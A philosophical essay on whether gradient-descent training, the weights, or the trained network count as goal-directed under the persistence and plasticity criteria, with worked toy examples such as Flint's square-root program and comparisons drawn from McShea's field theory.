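# Gradient descent as a goal-directed system: what the persistence and plasticity criteria say about training and the trained network

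## What persistence and plasticity are, and how a network is trained

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually find these weights by gradient descent, a procedure that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, works out which small change to each weight would help, makes the changes, and repeats. The measure of how badly the network does is called the loss. Training fairly reliably reaches a low loss, even though each run starts from different random weights and uses the examples in random order.

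Described this way, training sounds as if it has a goal. In the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to say what a homing missile has in common with a hunting falcon. They settled on two marks of goal-directed behavior, persistence and plasticity, and training seems to show both. But a training run has several parts, and it produces a network that can then act without further training, so we also need to ask which of these the goal would belong to.

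### The two marks

Persistence is the tendency of a thing on course for a goal to return to that course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to find a course to the same goal from many starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain both with a torpedo that steers by the sound of its target ship. The torpedo is persistent because, if a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back toward the ship once they have gone. It is also plastic because it will find the ship whether it is launched from the south or from the west.

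Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines persistence more strictly. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it responds to internal or external disturbances within a certain range by making compensating changes that keep it on its causal path to that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. Because the definition covers only a certain range of disturbances, a torpedo that cannot recover after straying out of earshot of the ship may still be persistent closer in. Tugby's definition of plasticity, like Nagel's, also includes different routes to the same outcome, but here the word covers only different starting points.

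"Persistence" and "plasticity" also have other meanings. In the mathematics of random walks, as Lee and McShea point out, "persistence" means continuing in the same direction, so a bacterium swimming steadily away from its food would have high persistence. In machine learning, "loss of plasticity" means a network's declining ability to learn new data after long training. This is different from plasticity as used here, and is better called "loss of trainability".

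### Marks without minds

Tugby traces the philosophers' interest partly to the self-regulating machines that spread through industry and warfare in the 1940s, such as thermostats, speed governors and heat-seeking missiles. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour with respect to its target. Richard Braithwaite made plasticity the distinguishing mark of goal-directed behaviour in a 1953 book, though *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj 2023) dates the concept to a 1947 paper. Ernest Nagel defended this line of thought in 1961 and returned to it in lectures at Columbia University in 1977. Later writers usually take the criteria of persistence and plasticity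 from his 1979 book, which reprints those lectures.

These authors wanted features of behaviour that an observer could identify without first deciding whether there was a mind behind it. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), Nagel praised Sommerhoff for seeking an account that would cover people, organisms incapable of intentions, and inanimate systems. Nagel's own example was a tadpole's development into a frog, which he thought was goal-directed even though nothing in the tadpole's genetic material much resembles a desire or a belief.

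The designer's wishes don't determine a system's goal either. Tugby recalls a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a weapon's organization directs it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intention. On this approach, the weapon's goal depends on how the weapon works. By the same reasoning, engineers' desire for a low loss does not show that training has low loss as its goal, still less that the finished network does.

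Readers of Nagel disagree about how far he confined himself to behaviour. Lee and McShea group him with the mechanistic writers because he asked how the parts of a system respond to one another, while Okasha reads him as seeking a purely behavioural definition. Both readings have some support, since an observer can see persistence and plasticity from outside, but Nagel added a condition about a system's variables, meant to exclude cases like a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl.

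Nagel started from behaviour because we cannot observe the program that controls an organism, so our judgement that the organism has a goal must be based on something else. Okasha objects that this confuses how we recognize a goal-directed process with what makes it goal-directed. Nagel's reason is even weaker for neural networks, because engineers can inspect every weight and gradient, even if they don't understand what the numbers mean. Anyone who applies the behavioural criteria to training therefore needs a better defence than that nothing else can be observed.

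It is also unclear how objective Nagel thought the whole classification was. Okasha says that Nagel assumed goal-directedness to be a real scientific property. But Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book that leaves the question open. In it, Nagel observed that physicists before Newton counted falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that people have reclassified such systems as they learned more about the mechanisms.

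Persistence and plasticity are still used as marks of goal-directedness despite these disputes. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) takes both from Nagel and adds that goal-directedness "requires no intentionality". So neither mark rules out in advance that a training run is goal-directed.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model is a network that receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that might come next. The network converts the text to numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, and the last layer produces the probabilities. A change to one weight shifts the probabilities slightly. Large models have many billions of weights, but a network with ten works the same way.

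The loss measures performance as a single number. For a language model, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, averaged over the training text. A probability of one half for the right word gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero.

The gradient is a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Where the entry is positive the weight should come down, and where it is negative the weight should go up, so the procedure subtracts the gradient from the weights. It first multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size (also known as the learning rate), because the gradient describes the slope only at the place where the weights now stand. The whole update is:

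new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

or, in symbols, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ), where w stands for the weights, t counts the steps, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L.

A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show how gradient descent works. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest when w equals 3 and has gradient 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first gradient is −6, so the weight rises to 0.6. The next gradient is −4.8, and the weight rises to 1.08. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps the weight is within 0.04 of 3. If we then overwrite the weight with 10, the next updates bring it to 8.6, then 7.48, and so on back toward 3.

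This toy case shows both persistence and plasticity, but only if the step size is suitable. With a step size of 1.1, each update moves the weight past 3 and leaves it a fifth further away on the other side. Rosenblueth and his colleagues described the same fault in machines and called it undamped feedback. Tugby cites it as a case in which a goal-directed machine may keep overshooting its target and never recover.

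### Random batches and the optimizer's memory

Computing the exact gradient means running the network on every training example before each step, which is far too slow with a large dataset. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, updates the weights, and draws another batch. If the draws are fair, the estimates are right on average. The typical error of a single estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. Because of these errors, the weights take a jittery path, and a step that helps on the current batch may well raise the loss on the full dataset.

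The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and most optimizers store information from earlier steps. An optimizer with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and updates the weights using that total rather than the latest gradient alone. At a common setting, it keeps nine tenths of the old total at each step and adds the new gradient, so about a third of a gradient's influence remains after ten steps. Errors that point in different directions from batch to batch partly cancel, while gradients that keep the same direction add up to larger weight changes.

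Adam (adaptive moment estimation), a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the step size. A weight moves by nearly the full step size if its gradients keep the same sign and a similar size from step to step, and hardly moves if they keep flipping sign. Adam has to store these two extra numbers for every weight, and they affect where the weights go next.

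Engineers stop training after a planned number of steps or when the loss stops improving. The weights usually stay fixed from then on. When a chatbot answers a question, only the text and the intermediate numbers that the network computes from it change from one word to the next. The loss, the training data and the optimizer's memory are not used unless a developer resumes training on new material.

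### What the marks ask of training

Lee and McShea note that persistence and plasticity can also describe movement through a space that isn't physical. A thermostat, for example, steers the temperature of a house through a range of possible temperatures. In training, the space is all possible settings of the weights, and each run starts from a random setting. An experimenter can therefore test plasticity by training the same network from many different initial weights and checking whether the runs reach a similarly low loss.

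The comparison has to be between losses because the weights will differ. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. So the target set of training (the states toward which a system tends to move) cannot be a single setting of the weights.

Plasticity may be better evidence of goal-directedness in training than in a petri dish. Nagel asked only whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea replaced this test with a measure of how much longer the path gets as the starting point moves further away, because in one or two dimensions, without barriers, even a random walk eventually reaches the goal. A random walk among millions of weights is not guaranteed to do so, and is therefore a poor explanation if training reaches low loss from many starting points.

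Testing for persistence takes more than one test because a training run can be disturbed in several ways. Batch noise disturbs it at every step. This noise counts as a disturbance under Tugby's definition, which allows for disturbances from inside the system. If unopposed, the noise would accumulate and carry the weights away from any region of low loss. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes goal-directed systems in terms of deflecting and restoring forces. This distinction suits training well, since errors in the batch gradients deflect the weights and the average gradient pulls them back.

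An experimenter can also interfere directly by pausing a run, overwriting some of the weights with random numbers and resuming it. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to starting a new run from the damaged weights, because each update depends only on the current weights. The distinction between persistence and plasticity then nearly disappears, which agrees with Lee and McShea's remark that persistence can in principle be understood as a tendency to move toward the goal from any point. The distinction returns with momentum or Adam, because for a while after the damage the optimizer still carries gradients from the old position, and they push the weights in directions that suited that position.

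Changing the data is a less straightforward disturbance because it also changes the loss function, so weights that gave a low loss before the change may give a high one after it. The nearest parallel is a torpedo whose target ship turns away. The angle of the sound shifts and the parts of the torpedo work together to move the rudder, but the target is still the same ship. A run that reaches a low loss on the new data has persisted if its goal is described as "low loss on whatever data arrive", but has gone somewhere else if its goal is described as "low loss on the original data".

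The tests apply differently to a trained network, whose weights are fixed. If some of those weights are overwritten, nothing restores them. If the network shows persistence or plasticity, it does so in its behaviour. For example, a network that steers a robot might bring it to the door from any corner of the room, and do so again after somebody pushes the robot aside. The outcome here is reaching the door, which can be described without mentioning a loss.

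Views differ on what, if anything, has the goal. One view is that the whole training system has it, meaning the weights, optimizer, loss and data running together on a computer. A second is that only the weights have it, while training changes them, and that the rest are surroundings that guide them. A third is that the trained network has it, and that the goal lies in what the network does once its weights are fixed. A fourth is that none of these has a goal, because a thing can return to a course, and reach the same end from many starts, without being directed at anything.

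## The view that the goal belongs to the whole training system

The best case for this view comes from "The ground of optimization" (2020), an essay about optimization in general by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint. Flint described both a program that solves a mathematical problem and a team of people building a house as optimizing systems. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of configurations (its target set) from anywhere in a larger set (its basin of attraction), and that keeps tending toward the same target set if something disturbs it on the way.

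For the builders, the target set contains every arrangement of the materials that matches the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. If the disturbance is large enough to remove the builders too, the wall stays down, because the site has left the basin.

Flint's definition includes both older criteria, with plasticity as a wide basin and persistence as a tendency that survives disturbance. He also required the basin to be larger than the target set, which helped him with Daniel Filan's puzzle that some definitions of optimization absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a bottle. If a water molecule gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back. Training, by contrast, starts among the useless weight settings that make up nearly all the possibilities for a large network, and it usually ends at one of the rare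 settings with a low loss.

### Why Flint looks at the whole

Flint thought that the usual way of describing optimization, as something one thing does to another, often leads to questions with no answer. People say, for example, that a program optimizes the weights or that builders optimize a house. When a planet orbits a star, we can ask what each body contributes, but it would be odd to ask which of them is really doing the orbiting. He made the same point about a tree, which grows toward its full size from a seed or a stump. Its DNA may seem to control this growth, but DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and the cell needs water and sugar from the rest of the tree. So he asked only whether the tree and its patch of ground, taken together, tend toward a full-grown tree.

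Flint treated a computer running gradient descent in the same way. He insisted on describing the physical machine rather than a point moving through a mathematical space. The computer stores its current best estimate in memory and updates it at every step. The target set contains all the physical states of the computer in which that memory holds the correct answer, or the nearest number the machine can store. The basin contains all the states in which a working computer is running the algorithm. He chose this description because the estimate changes only when the rest of the machine changes it.

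The same is true of a neural network in training. Weights stored on a disk have no tendency to move toward low loss. The optimizer needs weights to update and a gradient to use, and the gradient depends on a loss and data. The weights move toward low loss only when all of these operate together, which is the main reason for saying that the whole training system has the goal.

For simplicity, Flint assumed that the function to be minimized in the computer example is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley and no humps. He said the algorithm would then certainly reach the minimum, given enough time. That also requires a suitable step size, as the one-weight network with a step size of 1.1 showed. Neural network losses are not convex, and neither is the function in Flint's most detailed example.

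### Finding the square root of two

That example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on the loss function (x² − 2)². The loss is zero at its two lowest points, √2 (about 1.414) and −√2, and positive everywhere else. Between those points it rises to a peak of 4 at x = 0.

The gradient is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.05, the update is

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.4 − 0.2x²)

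so each step multiplies the current estimate by 1.4 − 0.2x². Starting from 1.0, the multiplier is 1.2 and the next estimate is 1.2. The multiplier then falls to 1.112, which gives 1.334, and the next two estimates are 1.393 and 1.410. Close to √2, each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error.

Flint then supposed that we use a debugger to overwrite the estimate while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody changed a central variable halfway through. This one calculates the slope at the new value and continues from there. The table gives the results for several overwritten values.

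| Overwritten with | Next four estimates | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675, 0.883, 1.099, 1.273 | √2 |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393, −1.410 | −√2 |
| 3.4 | −3.10, 1.62, 1.417, 1.415 | √2 |
| 3.45 | −3.38, 3.01, −1.22, −1.35 | −√2 |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −54,000, about 31 trillion | never settles |

The first row shows what Flint described. The estimate climbs back, and once it converges, the output is the same as if nobody had changed the estimate.

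Overwriting the estimate with 3 has a different result. The slope there is so steep that one step carries the estimate past both √2 and 0, to −1.2, and it then settles at −√2. The loss at −√2 is also zero, so by that measure the program has recovered completely. But Flint gave this example a target set containing only the state in which the estimate equals √2, and by that description the program has failed. The natural fix is to put both roots in the target set. His definition allows this, since he says elsewhere that a disturbance may send a system to a different member of the same set. The program's goal is then a low loss rather than the positive square root of two.

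Overwriting the estimate with 4 is more serious, because each step then moves it further from zero. Flint's claim that the initial estimate could be "any number whatsoever" is too strong. At √12 (about 3.46), the multiplier is exactly −1, so the estimate alternates between √12 and −√12 forever. Any estimate further from zero has a multiplier below −1, so its magnitude grows at every step.

A smaller step size would help, but some starting values will diverge at any fixed step size. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses this update exactly, using a version of the function whose lowest points are at 1 and −1. Translated to Flint's function, the result puts the limit at √(2 + 1/(2 × step size)), provided the step size is below 0.125. Cutting the step size from 0.05 to 0.005 therefore moves the limit only from 3.46 to about 10.1.

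The program also fails at a few isolated points inside the limit. If the estimate is exactly 0, the gradient is zero, so the program stays on top of the hump. If the estimate is exactly √7 (about 2.65), the multiplier is zero and the next estimate is 0. Hofmann excludes 0 from his interval but overlooks the starts that lead to it. These starts hardly matter in practice, because a computer cannot store √7 exactly. Its next estimate would almost certainly land slightly to one side of 0, and the distance from 0 would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 per step until the estimate came near one of the roots.

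This is a problem only for Flint's description of the example, not for his definition. He said that every basin has an edge, and compared a system pushed over it to an organism that dies. With a step size of 0.05, the edges of this program's basin are at about 3.46 on either side of zero.

The edge isn't always so easy to find. In the table, the estimate settles at −√2 from 3, at √2 from 3.4 and at −√2 again from 3.45, and these switches get closer together as the starting value approaches √12. Similarly, Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved that for a family of simple models with many weights, arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights near the edge can lead to very different solutions, all with the lowest possible loss. When they added a penalty on large weights, the boundary between starts that converge and starts that diverge became a fractal,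 with fine structure at every scale. They use "basin of attraction" for the starts that lead to one particular solution. Flint's basin corresponds to what they call the convergence region, which combines the basins of all the best solutions. So we may be able to predict that a run will reach the target set, but not where in the set it will end up.

### What the program can and cannot survive

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, noted in a summary of Flint's essay that if we overwrite the weights while a gradient descent program is running, it will probably still work, but if we change any other variable, it will probably stop working. The training system therefore persists through some disturbances but not others.

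The square-root program supports his view, though not for every change. Its most obvious other variable is the step size. The program still works from ordinary starting values if the step size is raised from 0.05 to 0.06. At 0.14 it never gives an answer, because the estimates from almost any nearby start end up alternating between about 1.12 and 1.59. Hofmann shows that such a cycle appears as soon as the step size passes 0.125, and that larger steps produce longer cycles and then chaos. With a step size of 0.3, a run from 1.0 goes to 2.2, then to −5.3, and diverges.

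If we overwrite the estimate, the next gradient depends on the new estimate and usually points back toward a root. But a bad step size stays in place, because no line of the program compares it with anything, and the same is true of an error in the code that calculates the gradient. In a real training run, engineers may notice that the loss is rising and lower the step size, but then the system that recovers includes the engineers.

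This unevenness could count against the whole-system view, because if only the weights recover from disturbances, perhaps only the weights are directed at anything. Flint would reply that no system is robust in every respect. His example is a self-driving car, which can still reach its destination after somebody moves it to another street, but probably not after somebody scrambles the memory that holds its software. We don't conclude from this that the car's position, rather than the car, has the goal of reaching the destination. He took optimization to be a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

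The example also provides two better arguments for the whole-system view. One is that the same estimate can converge in one program and diverge in another. With a step size of 0.05, an estimate of 3 moves to −1.2 and then settles at a root. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to −5.4 and then diverges. The estimate is 3 in both cases, so we cannot say where it tends to go without specifying the step size and the loss whose gradient the program uses.

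The other argument comes from the optimizer's memory. Suppose we run the program with momentum, keeping nine tenths of the old total of gradients at each step. From 1.0, the estimate moves to 1.2 and then to 1.51. If we now overwrite it with 0.5, the next estimate is 0.96. Had we started the program afresh at 0.5, it would have been 0.675. Someone who knew only the current estimate could not tell which would come next. The current state of the whole program, including the total left over from earlier steps, determines its next state.

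If we count that memory as part of the system's state, momentum no longer separates persistence from plasticity. Overwriting the estimate puts the whole program in a new state, which is either in the basin or outside it. Being in the basin is enough unless disturbances continue, as batch noise does, in which case the system must also recover faster than they push it away.

### Scoring the runs

So far the evidence for persistence and plasticity has been a handful of runs. Lee and McShea proposed a way to measure each mark with a number. Their measure of persistence is

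P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes in some region, G is the number of those moves that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move there would bring it closer. Subtracting R removes the successes that chance would produce anyway, and dividing by 1 − R makes the highest possible score 1. On a line with no barriers, a random move has an even chance of being in the right direction, so R is 0.5. An entity that made 80 good moves out of 100 would score (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6, and one that moved at random would score about zero.

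For plasticity, they record how far the entity starts from the goal and how long a path it takes to get there, and repeat this for many starts. They then plot path length against starting distance and fit a straight line. If S is the slope of that line, plasticity is

Q = 1/S

An entity that always heads straight for the goal travels exactly its starting distance, so its slope and plasticity are both 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to an entity's path, its slope is 2 and its plasticity is 0.5.

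The square-root program gets the maximum score on both measures for any start between 0 and √2. In that range the multiplier is always greater than 1, so the estimate keeps rising but never passes √2. Every move is therefore good, which gives P = (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Because the estimate never turns back, the path from each start is as long as the distance to √2, so S and Q are both 1.

If the estimate starts at 2, it drops to 1.2 and then climbs back to √2. Each of these moves reduces the distance to the root, so persistence is still perfect, but the path is about 1.01 long for a starting distance of 0.59. If the estimate starts at 2.6, the first step takes it to 0.12, which is slightly further from √2, but the loss falls from 22.7 to 3.9. Hofmann proves that with a step size this small, the loss falls at every step from any starting point inside the limit. The scores therefore depend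 on whether we measure progress by the estimate's distance from the root or by the loss, as we must with neural networks.

Lee and McShea tried their measures on the bacterium *E. coli*, which everyone in this debate would readily call goal-directed when it swims toward food. The bacteria were in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily toward one end. They swim in straight runs separated by tumbles that turn them in a random direction, and the runs get longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea took each bacterium's position every half second from camera recordings, divided the channel into bands, and counted how many moves in each band went toward the higher concentration.

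In most bands the persistence score was only about 0.04, which means that about 52 moves in every 100 went the right way, compared with 50 by chance. The bias is reliable, since each of these bands contained more than 23,000 moves, but someone watching a single bacterium could easily miss it. Plasticity was much higher, at 0.714 with the finishing line in one place and 0.502 with it further up the channel. These plasticity scores are probably a little too high, because they include only bacteria that reached the line during the recording.

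They also tested a person, who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances from the source and was highest where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.176, because much of the search took place where there was no warmth to follow.

A few lines of code thus score higher than either a bacterium or a human being, but we can't conclude from this that the program is more goal-directed. Lee and McShea put little weight even on the difference between the bacterium and the person, because the two tasks were so different. The program's task is easier than both. It calculates the exact slope at every step, while the bacterium has only a faint chemical signal in a fluid that keeps pushing it around. Training with random batches is a fairer comparison, but experiments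 are needed to show whether real networks do well under that kind of noise.

Lee and McShea also warned that their scores cannot be used to decide what counts as goal-directed. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no score above which a system qualifies. A training run with a high score shows a high degree of persistence and plasticity, but anyone who doubts that these are enough for having a goal will still doubt that the run has one, even if it scores 1.

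The scores also don't favour the whole training system over the weights. To calculate them, we have to pick something that moves and somewhere for it to go. In the square-root program, we picked the estimate and treated the step size and the loss as fixed conditions. A defender of the whole-system view would say that this was only a convenient way to record what the whole program did, while someone who thinks the goal belongs to the weights would say that we measured the right thing.

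### What the view commits us to

Flint reserved the phrase "goal-directed agent" for a narrower class than optimizing systems, such as robots that move objects to a chosen place. He counted a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, and he did not say that every optimizing system has a goal. His essay therefore supports the view that the goal belongs to the training system only if we add that a goal, in Nagel's sense, requires no more than persistence and plasticity. Many philosophers would reject that addition. Flint even counted a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one, and Nagel wanted to exclude cases like this.

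Even with the addition, the view is only a claim about the tendency of a physical system, not a claim about a mind. Flint considered the objection that a tree cannot be optimizing because it doesn't intend anything, and he set the question of intention aside. Someone who says that a training system has low loss as its goal can likewise deny that the system represents low loss, wants it, or would mind failing to reach it. The system does use the loss to calculate the gradient, but that doesn't imply that it cares about the loss, any more than a thermostat's use of the temperature implies that it cares about the temperature.

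On this view, the system that tended toward low loss no longer exists once the engineers stop the run, though the weights still give a low loss. Flint's example of an AI system that is not an optimizing system was a trained network that identifies faces, which simply turns an image into an answer. His definition does allow a network that steers a robot to be part of a new optimizing system, together with the robot and the room. That system would have a different target set, so it would not inherit its goal from training merely because the network was trained.

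Flint's definition leaves open where to draw the system's boundary and which space of configurations to use when comparing the target set with the basin. The weights depend on the rest of the training system, but this doesn't prove that the goal belongs to the whole. What a match does when struck depends on the air as much as on the match, since it needs oxygen to light, but we still call the match flammable, rather than the match and the air together. The weights might have a goal in the same way, with the optimizer, loss and data as the conditions under which they show it.

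## The view that the goal belongs to the weights while they are being trained

Daniel McShea, the biologist who devised the persistence and plasticity scores with Lee, also has a theory of how things come to be persistent and plastic, which he calls field theory. He has developed it in papers since 2012, several of them with Gunnar Babcock. His web page *Teleology* explains his view that every goal-directed system consists of an entity moving within a larger field that directs it. If he is right and training has this structure, the goal belongs to the weights.

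His usual example is a sea turtle, which returns to breed at the beach where it hatched, often from hundreds of miles away, and finds its way by the earth's magnetic field. The turtle is persistent because, if a current drags it off course, it can still use the field at its new position to work out which way to swim. It is also plastic, since the field is everywhere and the turtle can set out from almost anywhere.

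Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, divide such a system into three levels. The turtle is the goal-directed entity. Above it is the directing field, the larger structure that surrounds and guides it. Below it are the mechanisms inside the turtle, such as its brain, which allow it to respond. They regard the mechanisms as essential but say that only the field directs the turtle, because only the field carries information about the way to the beach.

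Experiments that remove the field support this division. Some dung beetles roll their dung in a straight line at night by the light of the Milky Way. When researchers blocked the beetles' view of the sky with small head shields, they lost their way, although their brains and legs worked as before. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, add that sunflowers stop swinging from east to west in a greenhouse where the light stays in one place.

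Without a field, an entity would need a fixed list of movements, like a self-driving car with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance. Such a list works badly when the starting point changes, as the one-weight network shows. In the run that started at 0, the updates were 0.6, 0.48, 0.384 and so on, adding up to almost 3. If we replay them from a starting weight of 10, the weight ends up near 13. Gradient descent brings the weight back from 10 to 3 because it calculates each update from the slope at the weight's current position.

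### The three levels in training

Babcock and McShea don't discuss neural networks in these papers, so applying their theory to training extends it. The natural way to apply it is to treat the weights as the entity, the loss over the data as the field, and the arithmetic that calculates and applies each update as the mechanism. The theory can cover weights, which don't move through physical space, because Babcock and McShea say that a field can direct changes in an entity's state as well as its location. Chemical gradients in an embryo, for example, direct which genes a cell expresses.

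On this view, the weights are goal-directed, and the algorithm that moves them is not. Similarly, we say that the turtle is heading for the beach, but not that its neurons or the earth's magnetic field are. Flint could reply that the turtle and the field form one optimizing system, and he would predict the same movements. But field theory better explains why, as Shah noticed, a training run can withstand some disturbances but not others.

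According to field theory, the weights recover and the other parts don't, because the field guides the entity but nothing guides the field or the mechanism. A turtle can correct its course after a storm, but it cannot repair the earth's magnetic field. Similarly, training does not correct a wrong label in the data. This gives us a reason to treat the weights differently from the other parts, though it doesn't prove that the whole system lacks a goal.

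McShea adds that a goal-directed entity needs some freedom to wander, since without errors it would have nothing to recover from. Gradient descent with exact gradients allows almost no such freedom. The slope determines each step, so the weights can show persistence only if somebody interferes. Ordinary training uses random batches, which make the weights wander constantly, so it is a better example for field theory than the square-root program.

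The mechanism is harder to locate in the weights, because the optimizer is separate from them, whereas a turtle's brain is part of the turtle. Some of the mechanism does lie in the weights, since the computer finds the gradient by passing error signals backward through the network and multiplying them by the current weights. We could also count the optimizer and its memory as part of the entity, though that depends on where the system's boundary lies.

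A good reason to count them is that the field does less of the directing than Babcock and McShea claim. All sea turtles swim in the same magnetic field, yet they return to different beaches, because each turtle imprinted as a hatchling on the field near its own beach. The field gives the turtle its position, but something inside the turtle determines which beach it heads for.

Training fits the theory better in this respect, because the loss fixes where the target is. The 3 in (w − 3)² is part of the loss, not the update rule. But the update rule determines whether the weight moves toward the target or away from it. If a programmer changes the minus sign in the rule to a plus, the first step from 0 goes to −0.6 instead of 0.6, and the weight keeps moving away from 3. Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism with a genetic switch that makes it avoid light instead of seeking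 it, and say that the light directs it either way. That is reasonable if "directs" means "supplies the information about location", but in that sense the field doesn't explain why the weights move toward a low loss rather than a high one.

### The parallel with natural selection

Within field theory, the closest parallel to training is natural selection. More than 130,000 years ago, white-throated rails from Madagascar reached the island of Aldabra. Aldabra probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and flying may have put them at risk of being blown out to sea. Their descendants became flightless. The sea later covered the island, and the flightless rails died out. When the island re-emerged, the same species arrived from Madagascar and evolved flightlessness again.

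In field theory, the rail lineage is the entity and the island's ecology is the field. Random variation must often have pushed the lineage away from flightlessness, and selection brought it back, so the lineage was persistent. Under the theory, the second arrival is also evidence of plasticity, but this evidence is weak because both populations came from the same ancestral species and so started with similar traits. Training runs that start from different random weights are a better test of plasticity.

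| Level | Sea turtle | Aldabra rail | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Earth's magnetic field | Ecology of the island | Loss over the data |
| Entity | Turtle | Lineage | Weights |
| Mechanism | Brain, senses and muscles | Genes and reproduction | Calculation of each update |

Training resembles the evolution of the rail more than the journey of the turtle. The rail lineage became flightless because some birds left more offspring than others. The lineage has no brain or sense organs, and no bird was trying to bring this about. An ecology can act on wings, metabolism and plumage at once, much as the loss has a slope for every weight. The main difference is that selection can act only on variants that have already appeared, while gradient descent calculates which small changes would help before making them. In both cases, the next change depends on present conditions, so we don't need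 to suppose that a future result causes it.

*Agency as Internal Control* describes the rail lineage as goal-directed but denies that it is an agent, because its direction comes from the island. An agent must direct its own parts through fields inside it. The weights seem to be in the same position as the lineage, so we can say that they have a goal during training without saying that training creates an agent.

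Field theory also treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that the degree depends on how many levels of fields and entities are nested inside one another and how many such systems run side by side. A dung beetle ranks high, and a ball in a bowl, which they accept as a minimal case of goal-directedness, ranks very low. However well the weights score on persistence and plasticity, by this standard they are probably closer to the ball than to the beetle, because one loss directs one set of numbers with little nested structure inside it.

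### Whether the loss is a physical field

Babcock and McShea require fields to be physical, and field theory does not count a trend as goal-directed if it results from mathematics alone. For example, the variation among the members of a population cannot be less than zero, so a population of identical animals can only stay the same or become more varied, and nothing physical directs that trend. But if the average size of birds rises because very small birds cannot survive and lineages can't spread below a minimum size, the trend counts as goal-directed, because the limit is physical.

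The loss looks more like mathematics than like a magnetic field. The earth's magnetic field exists even in waters where no turtle has swum, but the loss at an unvisited setting of the weights is only the number that the computer would produce if it calculated the loss there. During training, the computer calculates the slope at one setting, moves the weights and calculates again. The landscape that people often describe, with a height for every setting, does not exist inside the computer. Even a network with only ten weights, each limited to ten values, would have ten billion settings, and a training run might visit a few thousand of them.

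The best reply is that the field consists of the stored data and the program that calculates the loss. Both are physical and present throughout the run, whatever the weights are. Changing them can also change how a weight moves. If the weight in our example is 4 and someone changes the stored 3 to a 5, the slope changes from 2 to −2 and the weight starts to rise instead of falling. A mathematical truth cannot make a difference in this way, because no change to a computer, or to a population of birds, could make a variance negative.

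Each update uses only a small batch of examples, but the training set as a whole can still direct the weights, as a field would, if the batches are fair samples of it. Babcock and McShea defend one of their own examples in a similar way. Caribou in the Arctic move away from mosquitoes, though each caribou meets only individual insects. Alaska's Arctic mosquitoes weigh about 96 million pounds in total at the summer peak, and they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. Babcock and McShea argue that at this scale the whole population acts like a chemical gradient and directs the herd toward places with fewer mosquitoes.

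This reply does less to meet the requirement that the field contain the entity. A caribou herd is physically inside the mosquito population, but the weights and the data are stored side by side in the computer's memory. The weights are "within" the loss only in the sense that the loss has a value and a slope at every setting of the weights. McShea allows for this in *Machine wanting* (2013), where he writes that containment can in principle be virtual and that a standard computer might therefore be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants. He adds that goal-direction probably works better with physical containment, which may require a new kind of hardware.

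Virtual containment seems to be enough here. Physical containment matters for the turtle because it makes guidance available wherever the turtle goes, and the stored data and program do the same for the weights. Someone who insists on the physical containment that Babcock and McShea describe in their later papers would have to reject the weights as an example and explain how a training run is persistent and plastic without a field. Babcock and McShea don't claim this is impossible. They present field theory as a regularity among known systems rather than a definition of goal-directedness, so training could be an exception.

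### Reinforcement learning

A field must also change slowly compared with the entity it directs. The turtle could not find its beach if the magnetic field shifted every time it turned. Babcock and McShea say that larger structures usually meet this condition because the things inside them have too little mass and power to move them.

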